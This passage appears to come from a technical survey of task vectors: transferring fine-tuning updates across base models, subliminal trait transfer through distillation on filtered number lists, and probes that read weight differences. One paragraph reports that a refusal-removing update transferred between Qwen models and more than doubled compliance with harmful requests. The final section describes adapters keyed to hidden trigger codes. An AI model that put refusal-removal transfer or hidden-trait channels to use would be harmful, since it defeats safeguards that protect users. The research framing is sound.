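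This result is weak evidence of translation. A rotation of a layer 768 units wide has about 295,000 adjustable numbers, so U could learn much of the task from the labels by itself. Fine-tuning B on the same images gave 72.9 percent, slightly more than the converted vectors did. Kawamoto and colleagues emphasize that their method keeps the tasks separate and reusable, which is a practical advantage. To show that the source vector contributes, they would need to train U on a random update with the same singular values.

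### Rebuilding the effect from scratch

ARIADNE, a later method by Rinaldi and colleagues, measures how fine-tuning changed A's activations. It then calculates a new update for B that should cause the same change, rather than converting the source's weights.

1. Pair the blocks of the two models by relative depth. Block j of B, counting from zero, gets block round(j(D_A − 1)/(D_B − 1)) of A, where D is the number of blocks.
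2. Run A, its fine-tuned version and B on the same images. Find the rotation Q that best aligns the outputs of the paired blocks in the two bases.
3. Compute the aligned change D = (S_ft − S_base)Q from A's activations before and after fine-tuning. This is the quantity that doesn't depend on how A's coordinates are turned.
4. In each block of B, take the last matrix of the feed-forward layer and find the change ΔW that best produces D.

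The fourth step is a ridge regression, which is ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. If H holds the inputs to that matrix in B, and both H and D have had their averages subtracted, then

ΔW = (HᵀH + ρI)⁻¹ HᵀD

where ρ sets the strength of the penalty. A change to the layer's bias takes care of the averages. Without the penalty, the calculation was unstable, because a few images don't determine so many weights.

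The update involves an approximation that could matter. D is the total change after a block, including what earlier blocks contributed, but each block's update is meant to produce all of D by itself. The residual stream adds these changes together, so the result should tend to overshoot. A scaling coefficient chosen on validation data can only partly correct this.

ARIADNE still does well when the two models differ in size. Moving vectors from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14, which is wider and has twice as many blocks, raised the larger model's average on eight tasks from 73.9 to 84.5 percent with ten batches of images. This is about half the gain from fine-tuning the larger model directly, which gives 94.6 percent. Moving vectors in the other direction raised the smaller model's average from 67.0 to 79.0 percent, a little under half the gain from fine-tuning it.

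The gains varied widely between tasks. Accuracy rose from 67.7 to 90.9 percent on house numbers and from 58.6 to 84.2 percent on traffic signs. It didn't change on car models, which is understandable, since the fine-tuned source was barely better at them than the unmodified target. The result for scene recognition is harder to explain, because fine-tuning had raised the source from 70.0 to 78.6 percent, but the target gained only 0.2 points.

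Rinaldi and colleagues also changed parts of the method one at a time. Using a random rotation Q removed the whole gain. Pairing the blocks in reverse order left about a third of it, and shifting every pair by one block lowered the result by between 0.3 and 2.2 points. The method therefore works with a rough match between blocks but not with an arbitrary rotation. The changes that the new updates caused in the target's final layer were generally most similar to those from direct fine-tuning on the same task.

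In language models, the results depended on which ability was transferred. Moving instruction following from the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights to the one with 1.5 billion raised the IFEval average from 25.4 to 43.5 percent, close to the 43.8 percent of the larger model's own instruct version. Moving mathematics from a model with 1.5 billion weights to one with 3 billion raised GSM8K only from 73.9 to 75.1 percent. A change that removes a model's refusals also transferred, and the share of harmful requests that the 1.5-billion model didn't refuse rose from 27.9 to 67.9 percent.

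The size of ARIADNE's advantage over the rotation methods is less certain. In their own tests, Rinaldi and colleagues measured a gain of only 3.2 points for BiCo on the move from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14, while Son and colleagues report 12.9 points for a similar move with fewer images. Part of the gap comes from an arithmetic error by Son and colleagues, whose eight baseline scores average 73.0 percent, not the 70.3 they print. The corrected gain for BiCo is 10.2 points, which is about the same as ARIADNE's and still far above what Rinaldi and colleagues measured. The same correction lowers Son and colleagues' figure for THESEUS from 4.7 to 2.0 points, close to the 1.7 that Rinaldi and colleagues found.

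### What the sign test credits

The highest score in any of these studies comes from a test that nobody could use in practice. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* fine-tunes B on the task, takes the signs of the resulting vector τ_B, and gives them to the source vector. This is an oracle test, because it uses the answer. Deleting the entries of τ_A whose signs disagree with τ_B gave 85.7 percent on the five tasks. Flipping them instead, so that the update is

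|τ_A,i| · sign(τ_B,i)

gave 92.9 percent, only 1.8 points below fine-tuning.

Replacing the signs of τ_A with the target's keeps only the sizes of its entries. B's own fine-tuning determines the direction in which each weight moves, so the source may contribute very little. In the two-weight network, for example, the base (1, 3) outputs 3 when the right answer is 2.25, and adding the vector (0.125, 0.125) from the base (1, 1) makes the error larger. Giving that vector the target's signs turns it into (−0.125, −0.125), which lowers the output to about 2.52. Both of the source vector's original signs were wrong, and any other vector with entries of the same size would have worked equally well after the sign change.

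The signs alone carry a great deal of information in a large network too. Suppose the entries of τ_B follow a normal distribution. A vector with the right signs and entries of equal size has a cosine similarity of √(2/π), or about 0.80, with τ_B. If the sizes are instead drawn from a normal distribution independently of the task, the similarity is 2/π, or about 0.64. Even a random vector has a similarity of about 0.45 after a mask deletes the entries whose signs differ from τ_B's. Unrelated vectors with millions of entries have a similarity near zero, so adding any of these three to the base model would probably produce much of the task performance. Real task vectors aren't exactly normal, but the test could clearly succeed even if the sizes of the source vector's entries contributed little.

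The missing control is to keep τ_B's signs and replace the sizes. One version would shuffle the sizes of τ_A's entries within each layer, which preserves how far each layer moves but breaks the link between a size and its weight. Another would use the sizes from a different task's vector. λ should be chosen separately for each version. If the shuffled sizes also reached about 93 percent, the source vector would have contributed almost nothing beyond a sensible length for each layer. If the shuffled sizes did clearly worse but the other task's sizes did not, τ_A's sizes would reflect which weights fine-tuning tends to move in general. We could conclude that τ_A's sizes carry information about this task only if they beat both replacements.

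For GradFix with a few examples, the paper comes close to such a control by also fine-tuning B for one step of AdamW on the same examples. AdamW's first step depends almost entirely on the gradient's signs, so it amounts to an update with the target's signs and equal sizes for all weights. With one example per class, this step reached 59.9 percent, compared with 54.5 for the base and 64.2 for flipping the source vector's signs to match the estimated ones. More than half of the gain was therefore available without any source vector. On ViT-L/14 with fifty examples per class, the single step beat GradFix, 75.3 to 74.3. The comparison isn't exact, because λ was tuned for GradFix while AdamW used a fixed step size. On the T5 language models, the single step gained nothing and GradFix gained 15 points, although the step may have been too short.

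The paper includes a random control for GradFix, which replaces τ_A with random numbers of the same average and spread and finds almost no gain (54.8 percent). The authors conclude that the source vector supplies valid information about the task. But they describe applying "the same" mask to the random vector. If that mask came from the signs of τ_A, about half of the random entries it kept would have had the wrong sign, and the control was bound to fail. Wrong signs seem the likelier explanation, since entries of equal size with the right signs gained more than 5 points.

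A further test in the paper gives more weight to entries that are large in both vectors. It multiplies each entry of τ_A by

max(0, tanh(τ_A,i · r_i))

where r is τ_B in the oracle version and −g in the practical one. The result was barely better than the unmodified base, even with τ_B (55.3 percent). The authors infer that directions transfer between models, whereas sizes are specific to each basin.

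The formula offers a simpler explanation. Fine-tuning used 2,000 steps with a learning rate that peaked at 0.00001, so a weight could move by about 0.01 at most. The product of two such changes is at most 0.0001, and tanh of a very small number is practically that number. The mask therefore shrinks every entry to a ten-thousandth of its size or less, and λ, which is at most 1, can't restore it. The model hardly moves from its base, regardless of what the sizes mean. A fair version would divide each vector by its typical entry before taking the product. The sign-flipping test supports the opposite of the paper's conclusion, because A's directions needed replacing but its sizes worked very well on B.

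### How much of the task is independent of the base?

The sign tests provide little evidence on this question, but the random control for THESEUS provides more. In that control, the information about B came from unlabelled images, and a real task vector produced many times the gain of a random one. A's vector therefore contained something about the task that was usable in B, despite B's different weights, width and pretraining data. The vector failed when applied unchanged but partly worked once the coordinates matched, as the shared-frame reading predicts. The strict exact-base reading can't explain that partial success.

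The best conversions recover roughly half of the gain from fine-tuning. The missing half could be knowledge that is usable only in A, or the methods could be losing it, since they assume pure rotations, match blocks roughly and use few images. More data still helped BiCo and ARIADNE at the largest amounts tested, so the methods probably cause at least some of the loss. The bases were also fairly similar. The image models all learned from captioned photographs, and each pair of language models came from a single family, either T5 or Qwen2.5. A task's content may therefore depend on the kind of training these bases share, even if it doesn't depend on one particular base.

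*Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* argues that task identity should be defined by functional behaviour rather than parameter values. ARIADNE supports the functional half of this claim, because it builds the new update from the task's effects without using any of the source's weight changes. It doesn't show that the weight changes carry no information about the task. THESEUS and BiCo convert the weight changes themselves, and between models of equal width the converted matrix has the same singular values as the original. An individual entry has no meaning at the same position in another base model, but the whole matrix pairs certain input directions with certain output directions, and this pairing keeps its meaning if one knows how the two models' directions correspond.

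Translating a task vector by its functional effects still requires a base model, because what carries over best is the difference in behaviour between the base and fine-tuned models. When Rinaldi and colleagues fitted ARIADNE's update to the fine-tuned activations instead of the change in activations, the average fell from 84.4 to 76.2 percent.

TransFusion finds one reordering for a pair of bases and uses it for every task, but BiCo estimates new rotations from each task's own images, and ARIADNE fits each update separately. The last two methods may therefore have found only a good match for each task, not a general translation between the two models. One test would be to learn the rotations once from unrelated photographs. If the two bases differ mainly in their coordinates, those rotations should work for any task vector.

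## Does a model's training on another model's outputs depend on a shared starting point?

Distillation can also transfer a task between models, without converting a weight change. One model (the teacher) produces outputs, and another (the student) is trained to reproduce them. This training produces the student's own weight changes, so there is no obvious reason the student should need to start from the teacher's base model.

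Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported an apparent exception in *Subliminal Learning*. They gave teacher language models a trait, such as a liking for owls, had them write lists of numbers, and filtered the lists to remove any reference to the trait. Students trained on these lists also came to like owls, but not when teacher and student had different base models. The researchers attributed this effect, called subliminal learning, to the shared starting weights. In terms of task vectors, their explanation is that the student's vector will point partly in the same direction as the teacher's.

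### One small step towards the teacher

Let θ₀ be the shared starting point and Δθ_T the teacher's weight change from there, which is its task vector. The student takes one gradient step of size η that reduces half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. The theorem says that if both changes are small enough, the student's change Δθ_S doesn't oppose the teacher's:

Δθ_S·Δθ_T ≥ 0

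This holds for any inputs the student trains on. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) restates the core of the proof, which requires only the first-order expansion around θ₀. Let J be the matrix of gradients of the student's training outputs at θ₀, with one row per output.

1. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔθ_T.
2. A gradient step multiplies this difference by ηJᵀ, so Δθ_S ≈ ηJᵀJΔθ_T.
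3. The product of the two changes is therefore Δθ_T·Δθ_S ≈ η‖JΔθ_T‖², which can't be negative.

If the teacher's change was a gradient step of size η_T on some loss L, then Δθ_T = −η_T∇L(θ₀), and the student's step changes L by about −(η/η_T)‖JΔθ_T‖². This quantity is never positive, so the student gets better at the teacher's task, or at least no worse, without training on it.

The proof uses J twice. In the first step it describes how the teacher's outputs respond to a weight change, and in the second how the student's do. They are the same matrix only because both models start at θ₀. With different starting points the product becomes

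η(J_SΔθ_T)·(J_TΔθ_T + d)

where J_S and J_T are the two models' gradient matrices and d is the difference between their outputs before the teacher learned anything. This can have either sign.

A network with three weights illustrates the theorem. A hidden unit multiplies the input by w, a task output multiplies the result by a, and an auxiliary output multiplies it by b. All three weights start at 1. Training on the task changes the teacher's weights (w, a, b) by (0.1, 0.1, 0), so for an input of 1 its task output rises from 1 to 1.21 and its auxiliary output from 1 to 1.1. A student starts from the same initial weights and is trained only to match the teacher's auxiliary output. The gradient of the student's auxiliary output is (1, 0, 1), so with η = 0.5 its weights change by (0.05, 0, 0.05), and its task output rises from 1 to 1.05.

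Real distillation takes many steps, and the guarantee would extend to all of them if they were small and J stayed fixed. After k steps the student's change would be [I − (I − ηJᵀJ)ᵏ]Δθ_T, whose inner product with Δθ_T can't be negative. But J changes as the models move. Zhang and Chen found that as the teacher moved further from the start, students first did better and then worse. The theorem also sets no minimum on the effect, which is zero to first order if the teacher's change doesn't alter its outputs on the student's inputs.

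### Matched and unmatched starts

Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. It had ten outputs for the digits and three auxiliary outputs that served no purpose. The teacher learned the digits. The student started with the same random weights as the teacher and learned to match only its auxiliary outputs, but it then recognised more than 50 percent of digits, far above chance.

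Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, compared matched and unmatched starts in a similar network.

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Different starting weights | 9.52% |
| No distillation | 8.37% |
| Same start, only the auxiliary output layer trained | 8.37% |
| Same start, only the earlier layers trained | 73.11% |

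The last two rows show that the knowledge reaches the digit outputs through the layers that both sets of outputs share.

The student's skill builds up over many steps, and on a typical step, matching the teacher is only very weakly aligned with learning the skill. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) compared the student's distillation gradient with the gradient for recognising digits. Their dot product was positive on 78 percent of steps, but their cosine similarity averaged only 0.0075. The student's final accuracy averaged 55 percent and ranged from 26 to 76 percent across runs.

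Starting from the same weights isn't always enough for a student to pick up a teacher's behavior. Zhang and Chen trained networks on digits and on pictures of clothing, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the weights the teacher had before this last step, and was trained only to match the teacher's digit outputs on digit images. In a small fully connected network, the student confused the clothes about 41% as often as the teacher. In two convolutional networks, which process an image patch by patch, the student hardly ever confused them. In those networks, the change that caused the teacher's confusion barely affected its digit outputs.

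The effect can be just as fragile in language models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that it weakened or vanished when a Qwen student's system prompt (the instruction at the start of a conversation) changed between training and testing. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), two Llama 3 students barely changed, even though an optimization method could approximately recover the teacher's hidden prompt from the same training data. So the teacher's outputs may contain a trait even when the student fails to pick it up.

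### The case that a shared start is required

Li and colleagues call shared initialization "a strict prerequisite". They argue this by extending the theorem to the student's predictions. When the teacher and student start from the same weights, the matrix that maps the teacher's learning signal to the student's digit outputs has the form MMᵀ, so it can't reverse the signal. Over many steps, they argue, a part of this form adds up, while the disturbances from changing gradients and other training examples average out.

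The derivation shows that, under its approximations, a shared start is enough to keep the signal from reversing. The claim that a shared start is also necessary rests on the 9.52 percent, but a student with different starting weights presumably had different output layers too. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of the output layers from that of the other starting weights in digit experiments, and concludes that the output layers have to be compatible but the other weights don't have to match closely.

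Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue from experiments on language models that the teacher and student must share a starting point. In their view, a preference for lions changes the numbers a model generates through accidental connections in its weights, and only a student with the same connections can learn the preference from those numbers. To test this, they added random noise to the weights of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The change in animal preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama, whereas noise should have weakened the effect if the connections were meaningful.

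This is fairly good evidence that accidental structure can carry a trait, although noise might also make a model easier to sway. Teacher and student always had identical noise, so the result doesn't show whether they need a shared starting point. Giving them different noise would test that. On this account, similar traits also needn't leave similar traces, but *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up traits related to the teacher's, with transfer clustering among similar traits. At least part of the signal therefore seems to reflect what the traits mean.

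### Transfer between different bases

"Shared initialization" means different things in the digit experiments and in language models. The digit networks start from random weights, so their initialization is the theorem's θ₀. A language model's initialization is its random weights before pretraining, but its θ₀ is the base model that pretraining produces. Two models pretrained from the same random weights, with their training text in a different order, share an initialization but have different base models.

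In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied these conditions separately. They used Pythia, a family of small open language models, mostly in the version with 160 million weights, and versions of OLMo with about a billion. They fine-tuned each teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with one animal, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only well-formed lists of one to ten numbers below 1,000. They then trained each student on 10,000 of these lists and scored it by the average probability it gave the animal in 50 new sentences.

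For every pair of bases, they typically tried ten combinations of training settings for the teacher and 30 to 56 for the student. Control students trained the same way on numbers from the teacher's unmodified base. Comparing students with these controls removes the effect of d, the difference that already existed between the models. A run counted as a success if the student gave the animal a higher probability than any control student for that pair did. The last two columns give the gain over the matched control in percentage points, for successful runs only.

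| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same base | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same base | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, same initialization, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
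| OLMo, different initialization, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia 160M and 410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

The effect between different bases is real but usually small. For Pythia models that differed in both initialization and data order, 5,010 runs succeeded, while random relabelling of treated and control runs gave more than 586 successes only 5 percent of the time. Every row passes this test, although lion on its own narrowly fails it for Pythia models with different initializations and the same data order. Where transfer between bases was large enough to examine, the student's preference rose for the teacher's animal and hardly at all for others. The largest Pythia gains often came after long training that also made the student worse at ordinary text.

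A shared initialization helped preferences pass between Pythia models but made no detectable difference between OLMo models trained on different corpora. Sharing a *base* helped much more. Tang and colleagues reran the pretraining of Pythia-160M with the same initial weights, data order and software on different hardware. Preferences passed between the rerun and the original only about as strongly as between models with different data orders. They also found that the public Pythia models labelled as having different initial weights had received the original's weights after the first step, so they pretrained new ones for the comparison.

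Transfer was often lopsided. An OLMo model trained on the C4 corpus was a strong teacher for models trained on two other corpora, and one trained on Dolma was a comparatively good student of both others. As with the mathematics vectors that worked in only one direction between OLMo 2 checkpoints, distance alone can't explain this. Tang and colleagues also passed preferences between checkpoints of a single pretraining run and fitted the results with

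transfer ≈ a_t·b_s + c·exp(−|t − s|/L)

where a_t measures how well checkpoint t teaches and b_s how readily checkpoint s learns. Only the last term depends on how close the two checkpoints are. The formula accounted for 95 to 98 percent of the variation in each of 13 sets of Pythia results, and the product alone for 85 to 97 percent. Closeness therefore added something, but most of the variation came from separate properties of the teacher and the student.

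### What the models still shared

The models in each of these pairs were still related in some ways. The Pythia models share a tokenizer, so they split text into the same units, and OLMo's tokenizer is similar. All the models learned to predict the next token in large, mostly English collections of text. Tang and colleagues also chose animals that every model already ranked fairly high, so the teacher strengthened a preference that the student could express from the start.

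Separately trained models may also share associations with particular numbers. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random draws that kept only how often each number came first in a list. For pairs with the same base, this preserved 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in Pythia and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. If two separately trained models both associate certain numbers with dogs, how often those numbers come first could be enough to transfer the preference from one to the other. This is a guess, because Tang and colleagues report the test only within a single model's training run.

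In a second series of experiments, the student continued ordinary text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs of Pythia and OLMo models and of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. In 13 pairs, a teacher built on a different base had more effect than one built on the student's own base. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the teacher's probabilities include the one for "bear". When Tang and colleagues used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and excluded 43 animal names, transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M almost disappeared, while some remained between models with the same base. Much of the transfer between different bases may therefore be ordinary distillation of words to which the teacher gives high probability.

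In other recent work, a different base still blocks transfer. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen3.6 teacher learned to count letters, and students then trained on its answers that were unrelated to counting. Students with the same base improved at counting by 16.8 percentage points in one set-up and 32.5 in another. A student built on Nemotron, a model from another family, scored 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 for its control. Direct training on the task raised its score to 80.9 percent, so it was capable of learning it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (November 2026) likewise describes a shared base as a condition for transfer.

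One failed pair doesn't contradict Tang and colleagues, since 86 percent of their runs between Pythia and OLMo failed to beat the best control. Letter counting may also be harder to pass on than a preference. A shared start could well be close to essential for small networks with random output layers, which have little else in common, but very helpful rather than essential for language models, which have learned from similar text.

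### Matching outputs and adding vectors

Whether a student can learn from a foreign teacher's outputs and whether the teacher's task vector would work on the student's base are separate questions. In the three-weight network, the answer can be yes to one and no to the other. Each student in the table starts with a task output of 1, and the teacher is the same as before. The middle column shows the change in the student's task output after one training step on the teacher's auxiliary output, minus the change in a control that matched the untrained teacher.

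| Student's start (w, a, b) | After matching the auxiliary output | After adding the teacher's task vector |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | +0.05 | +0.21 |
| (−1, −1, −1) | +0.05 | −0.19 |
| (1, 1, −1) | −0.05 | +0.21 |

The second student's weights are those of the teacher's base with every sign reversed, and it computes the same outputs. Its gradient is also reversed, so it learns the task by moving (−0.05, 0, −0.05), against the teacher's change. Adding the teacher's vector unchanged therefore makes it worse at the task. In the third student, the task output and the auxiliary output respond to the hidden unit in opposite directions, so training it to match the auxiliary output moves its task output in the wrong direction. Adding the teacher's vector still works because the two weights that matter for the task are the same as in the teacher's base.

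Training on another model's outputs gives the student its own task vector in its own coordinates, somewhat as ARIADNE fits a new update to a change in activations. The transfer that Tang and colleagues found between Pythia and OLMo, which don't even have the same number of weights, is therefore not evidence against the dependence of task vectors on their base. A failure of subliminal learning wouldn't prove that dependence either, since the two outputs might be related differently in the two models.

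Tang and colleagues took the average change in activations that fine-tuning caused in teachers built on Pythia-160M and added it, unconverted, to six other models with the same initialization. This raised the preference less than it did in Pythia-160M itself. After they accounted for the strength of the teacher's own preference, the size of this effect explained at most another 2.9 percent of the variation in how well those models learned from the teacher's numbers. They didn't add the teachers' weight changes to other bases. Doing so with the same six models would allow a direct comparison, because all of them have the same architecture.

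## What can be read from a weight difference without running the model?

A task vector can also serve as input data for a second network. Researchers can train this network on the weights of many fine-tuned models to predict what each one was trained on, without adding the vector to a model and testing the result. How well this works depends strongly on whether the models share a base.

### Model trees

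In *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024) use the term "model tree" for all the models fine-tuned from one base, directly or through other fine-tuned models. Two bases with the same architecture start separate trees if they were pretrained separately.

One experiment measured how much a shared starting point matters by training 1,000 small image networks, each on 25 classes picked at random from the same 50. Half of the networks started from the same network, which had been pretrained for one epoch on other classes. The rest each started from their own random weights. A linear classifier then predicted from each network's weights which 25 classes the network had learned. It was right 84.4 percent of the time for networks with the shared start and 50.2 percent of the time for those with random starts, where guessing gives 50 percent.

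Parameter symmetry alone could cause this failure. A linear classifier gives each position in the list of weights a fixed coefficient, which is of little use if the hidden units can end up in any order. Horwitz and colleagues suggest that even one epoch of shared pretraining might be enough to avoid the problem. However, the networks in the tree also shared their initial random weights, so telling which of the two mattered would require a third group with the same initial weights and no pretraining.

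More training examples from the same tree improved the classifier, but examples from other trees made it worse. With 350 models from one tree, accuracy on that tree was 84.4 percent. It fell to 75.2 percent when the training set also included a second tree and to 68.6 percent with a third, then rose to 72.4 percent with a fourth.

For large models, a linear classifier needs too many coefficients, often more than a billion. ProbeX, the method that Horwitz and colleagues propose, needs about 2.3 million. It multiplies a layer's weight matrix X by learned vectors u_l, called probes, and passes the results through a small network:

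y = T Σ_l M_l σ(Vᵀ Xᵀ u_l)

Here V shortens each result, σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and M_l and T turn the output into predictions. None of these steps requires running the whole fine-tuned model.

ProbeX was tested on 4,000 image classifiers, each fine-tuned on a random half of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. The classifiers came from four base models, a ResNet and three vision transformers with the same architecture but different pretraining (SupViT, MAE and DINO). ProbeX correctly predicted whether a class was in a model's training data 88.5 percent of the time for SupViT, 84.2 for ResNet, 76.5 for MAE and 70.5 for DINO. Guessing would give 50 percent, and each class made up only 2 percent of a model's training data.

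ProbeX also worked on adapters for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, where each adapter had been trained on five to ten pictures of one kind of object. Horwitz and colleagues trained ProbeX to match an adapter's weights with a text description of its object. It picked the right description 89.8 percent of the time for 30 kinds of object absent from ProbeX's training data. But ProbeX doesn't work on models fine-tuned from a base it wasn't trained on, so each new base needs a new ProbeX.

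### Subtracting the base

If all the models in a tree start from the same weights, those weights can be removed from the input. *The Reference Matters* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this in stages, starting with MVProbe, a successor to ProbeX that applies probes to a layer's weight matrix W, its transpose, and the products WᵀW and WWᵀ. An entry of WᵀW is the dot product of two columns of W, so it measures how similarly the layer treats two of its inputs.

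With W₀ for the base's weights in the same layer, their first change was to replace W by W − W₀, which is that layer's part of the task vector. They also replaced the products by their changes, for example

WᵀW − W₀ᵀW₀

This is not the product of the difference with itself. If Δ = W − W₀, it equals

W₀ᵀΔ + ΔᵀW₀ + ΔᵀΔ

so it still depends on the base. Suppose the layer has one weight, which fine-tuning moves from 3 to 3.1. The difference is 0.1 and its square is 0.01, but the change in the square is 9.61 − 9 = 0.61. The same difference on a base of 1 changes the square by only 0.21.

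Their reason for using the products comes from gradient descent. If h is the layer's input and g the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, one step changes W by −ηghᵀ. To first order, WᵀW then changes by

−η(Wᵀg hᵀ + h gᵀW)

and Wᵀg is the gradient with respect to the layer's *input*. The change in WᵀW therefore records which changes to the layer's inputs would have lowered the loss. Shin and colleagues derive this for plain gradient descent and leave adaptive optimizers open.

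The last change was to subtract a learned matrix W\* instead of W₀. W\* starts as the mean of the fine-tuned models in the training set and is trained together with the probes. The table gives percent accuracy on the same four trees and includes two comparisons, a random matrix of the base's size and the mean without learning.

| Subtracted from the weights | ResNet | SupViT | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
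| Nothing | 91.09 | 92.41 | 81.24 | 77.88 |
| Random matrix | 91.19 | 92.28 | 82.46 | 76.82 |
| Base | 96.82 | 95.93 | 83.84 | 77.89 |
| Mean of the fine-tuned models | 95.36 | 95.47 | 84.80 | 77.84 |
| Learned reference | 97.33 | 96.51 | 85.24 | 79.11 |

Subtracting the base helps a great deal for ResNet but not at all for DINO. When Shin and colleagues tested the inputs one at a time, subtracting DINO's base raised accuracy from 68.3 to 69.5 percent for W but lowered it for both products. The learned reference raised accuracy for all three inputs.

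Each method used the layer that worked best for it, which affects the ResNet column. In another experiment, every method used the same ResNet layer, and accuracy was 91.7 percent without subtraction and 96.5 percent after subtracting either the base or the learned reference. The evidence that the learned reference is better than the base is therefore weaker than the evidence that subtracting a sensible reference helps.

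### What the gain shows

Shin and colleagues conclude that a model's displacement from a reference holds much of the useful information, and its raw weights less. Their accuracies can't establish this within one tree. Anyone who knows W₀ can turn W into W − W₀ and back again, so both contain the same information about the training data. The contrast between two models doesn't depend on the reference either, because for any matrix R

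(W₁ − R) − (W₂ − R) = W₁ − W₂

Subtracting the base can change how easily a network learns to use the information. Suppose the base's response to two probes is (100, −100), and fine-tuning on two different sets of classes changes it to (101, −101) and (99, −99). MVProbe first rescales every response to a standard mean and spread, which turns both of these into (1, −1). If the base's response is subtracted first, they become (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and they stay different after rescaling. Real responses have thousands of entries, so rescaling loses much less, but the part that differs between models may still be small next to the part they share. Subtracting the base also helped by 0.6 to 3.3 points in tests on W alone without rescaling, so rescaling isn't the whole explanation.

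A further experiment supports this account. The probes are linear, so subtracting a reference only adds a constant to each response:

(W − W₀)U = WU − W₀U

where U holds the probes. Shin and colleagues therefore left the weights alone and let the network learn the constants directly. When the constants started at zero, ResNet accuracy was 91.11 percent, the same as with nothing subtracted. When they started at the values that subtracting the mean would give, it was 96.70. Both versions could represent exactly the same predictions, so the gap must come from where training started. (W\*, which ties all the constants to one matrix, reached 97.32 under the same conditions.)

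A comparison across trees could be more informative, because the base varies between trees. Shin and colleagues trained one network to interpret the responses from all four trees, having previously used a separate network for each. Sharing the network lowered average accuracy by 2.84 points with raw weights, 1.67 with the base subtracted and 1.44 with learned references. Differences are thus somewhat more comparable across trees than raw weights are. But each tree kept its own probes, trained for that tree, and these could do much of the translation between coordinates before the shared network receives the responses.

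Shin and colleagues pooled the Stable Diffusion adapters from four releases, versions 1.2 to 1.5. Given an adapter's weights, their classifier with a learned reference chose the correct class out of 850 in 99.0 percent of cases. This suggests that one classifier can handle differences from several closely related bases, as the shared-frame reading would predict. Leaving out all the adapters from one release during training would have been a more direct test.

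### The average as an origin

Training the reference does not seem to recover the base. For three of the four trees, the learned reference ended up further from the base than the mean was. For SupViT, the distance grew from 1.8 to 3.8 percent of the base's length. Starting W\* at the mean instead of the base changed accuracy by at most 0.32 points, whereas starting at a random matrix lowered it by about 2 to 8 points. So the base is one of several useful origins, all fairly close together.

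Shin and colleagues suggest that the plain mean sometimes does worse than the base because it also removes the average change from fine-tuning, and that change might help with prediction. This seems unlikely, because the average is the same for every model in the tree and so can't indicate which classes a particular model learned.

Some merging methods also measure their vectors from the average of the fine-tuned models. If θ̄ is the average of n models, then

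θ_i − θ̄ = τ_i − (average of the τ's)

so the base cancels, and nobody needs its weights to compute these centred vectors. The centred vectors always add up to zero, though. Adding all of them to θ̄ with one scaling coefficient gives back θ̄, whatever the coefficient. A merging method that uses this origin therefore has to alter the vectors first, for example by keeping only the strongest directions in each.

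Changing the origin also changes what a vector means. If the task vectors are (1, 0) for cars and (0, 1) for digits, their average is (0.5, 0.5), and subtracting it gives the centred vectors (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Centring has turned two orthogonal vectors into exact opposites, so adding the car vector now removes some of the digit change. With eight orthogonal task vectors of equal length, centring gives every pair a cosine similarity of −1/7. The near-orthogonality that Ilharco and colleagues measured therefore results partly from measuring from the base. A centred vector describes how one model differs from the average of a particular group, so it changes whenever that average does.

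### Readers that answer in words

Predicting one of 100 known classes is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what to look for. The simplest way to describe a weight change in words is to take its strongest directions and see which words the base model's output layer associates with them. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) tried this on three adapters connected with ALFWorld, a text game set in a household. For every adapter, most of the game's command words ranked first in at least one layer and direction, so the best matches didn't distinguish the adapters.

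General-purpose language models have a related problem. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), a model that wasn't trained to read weights got the structure from the network's weights, but the class names it gave seemed to come largely from its knowledge of public datasets.

Training a reader helps it interpret weight differences. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this called Diff Interpretation Tuning. The researchers made 4,760 LoRA adapters from one base model, each of which caused the model to bring up a particular topic when the prompt contained a secret code. They then trained one more adapter, the reader, on 4,660 of these. With the reader added, a fine-tuned model should correctly answer "What topic were you trained on?"

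On the other 100 adapters, another language model scored how close the answers were to the truth, from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the average was 4.76 with the reader and 1.21 without it. The reader was never given the secret codes, but a version trained to report them failed on all 100 test adapters for each of five models. A reader trained on topics scored only 1.25 on adapters that had learned news stories, and one trained on news stories scored only 1.22 on topics.

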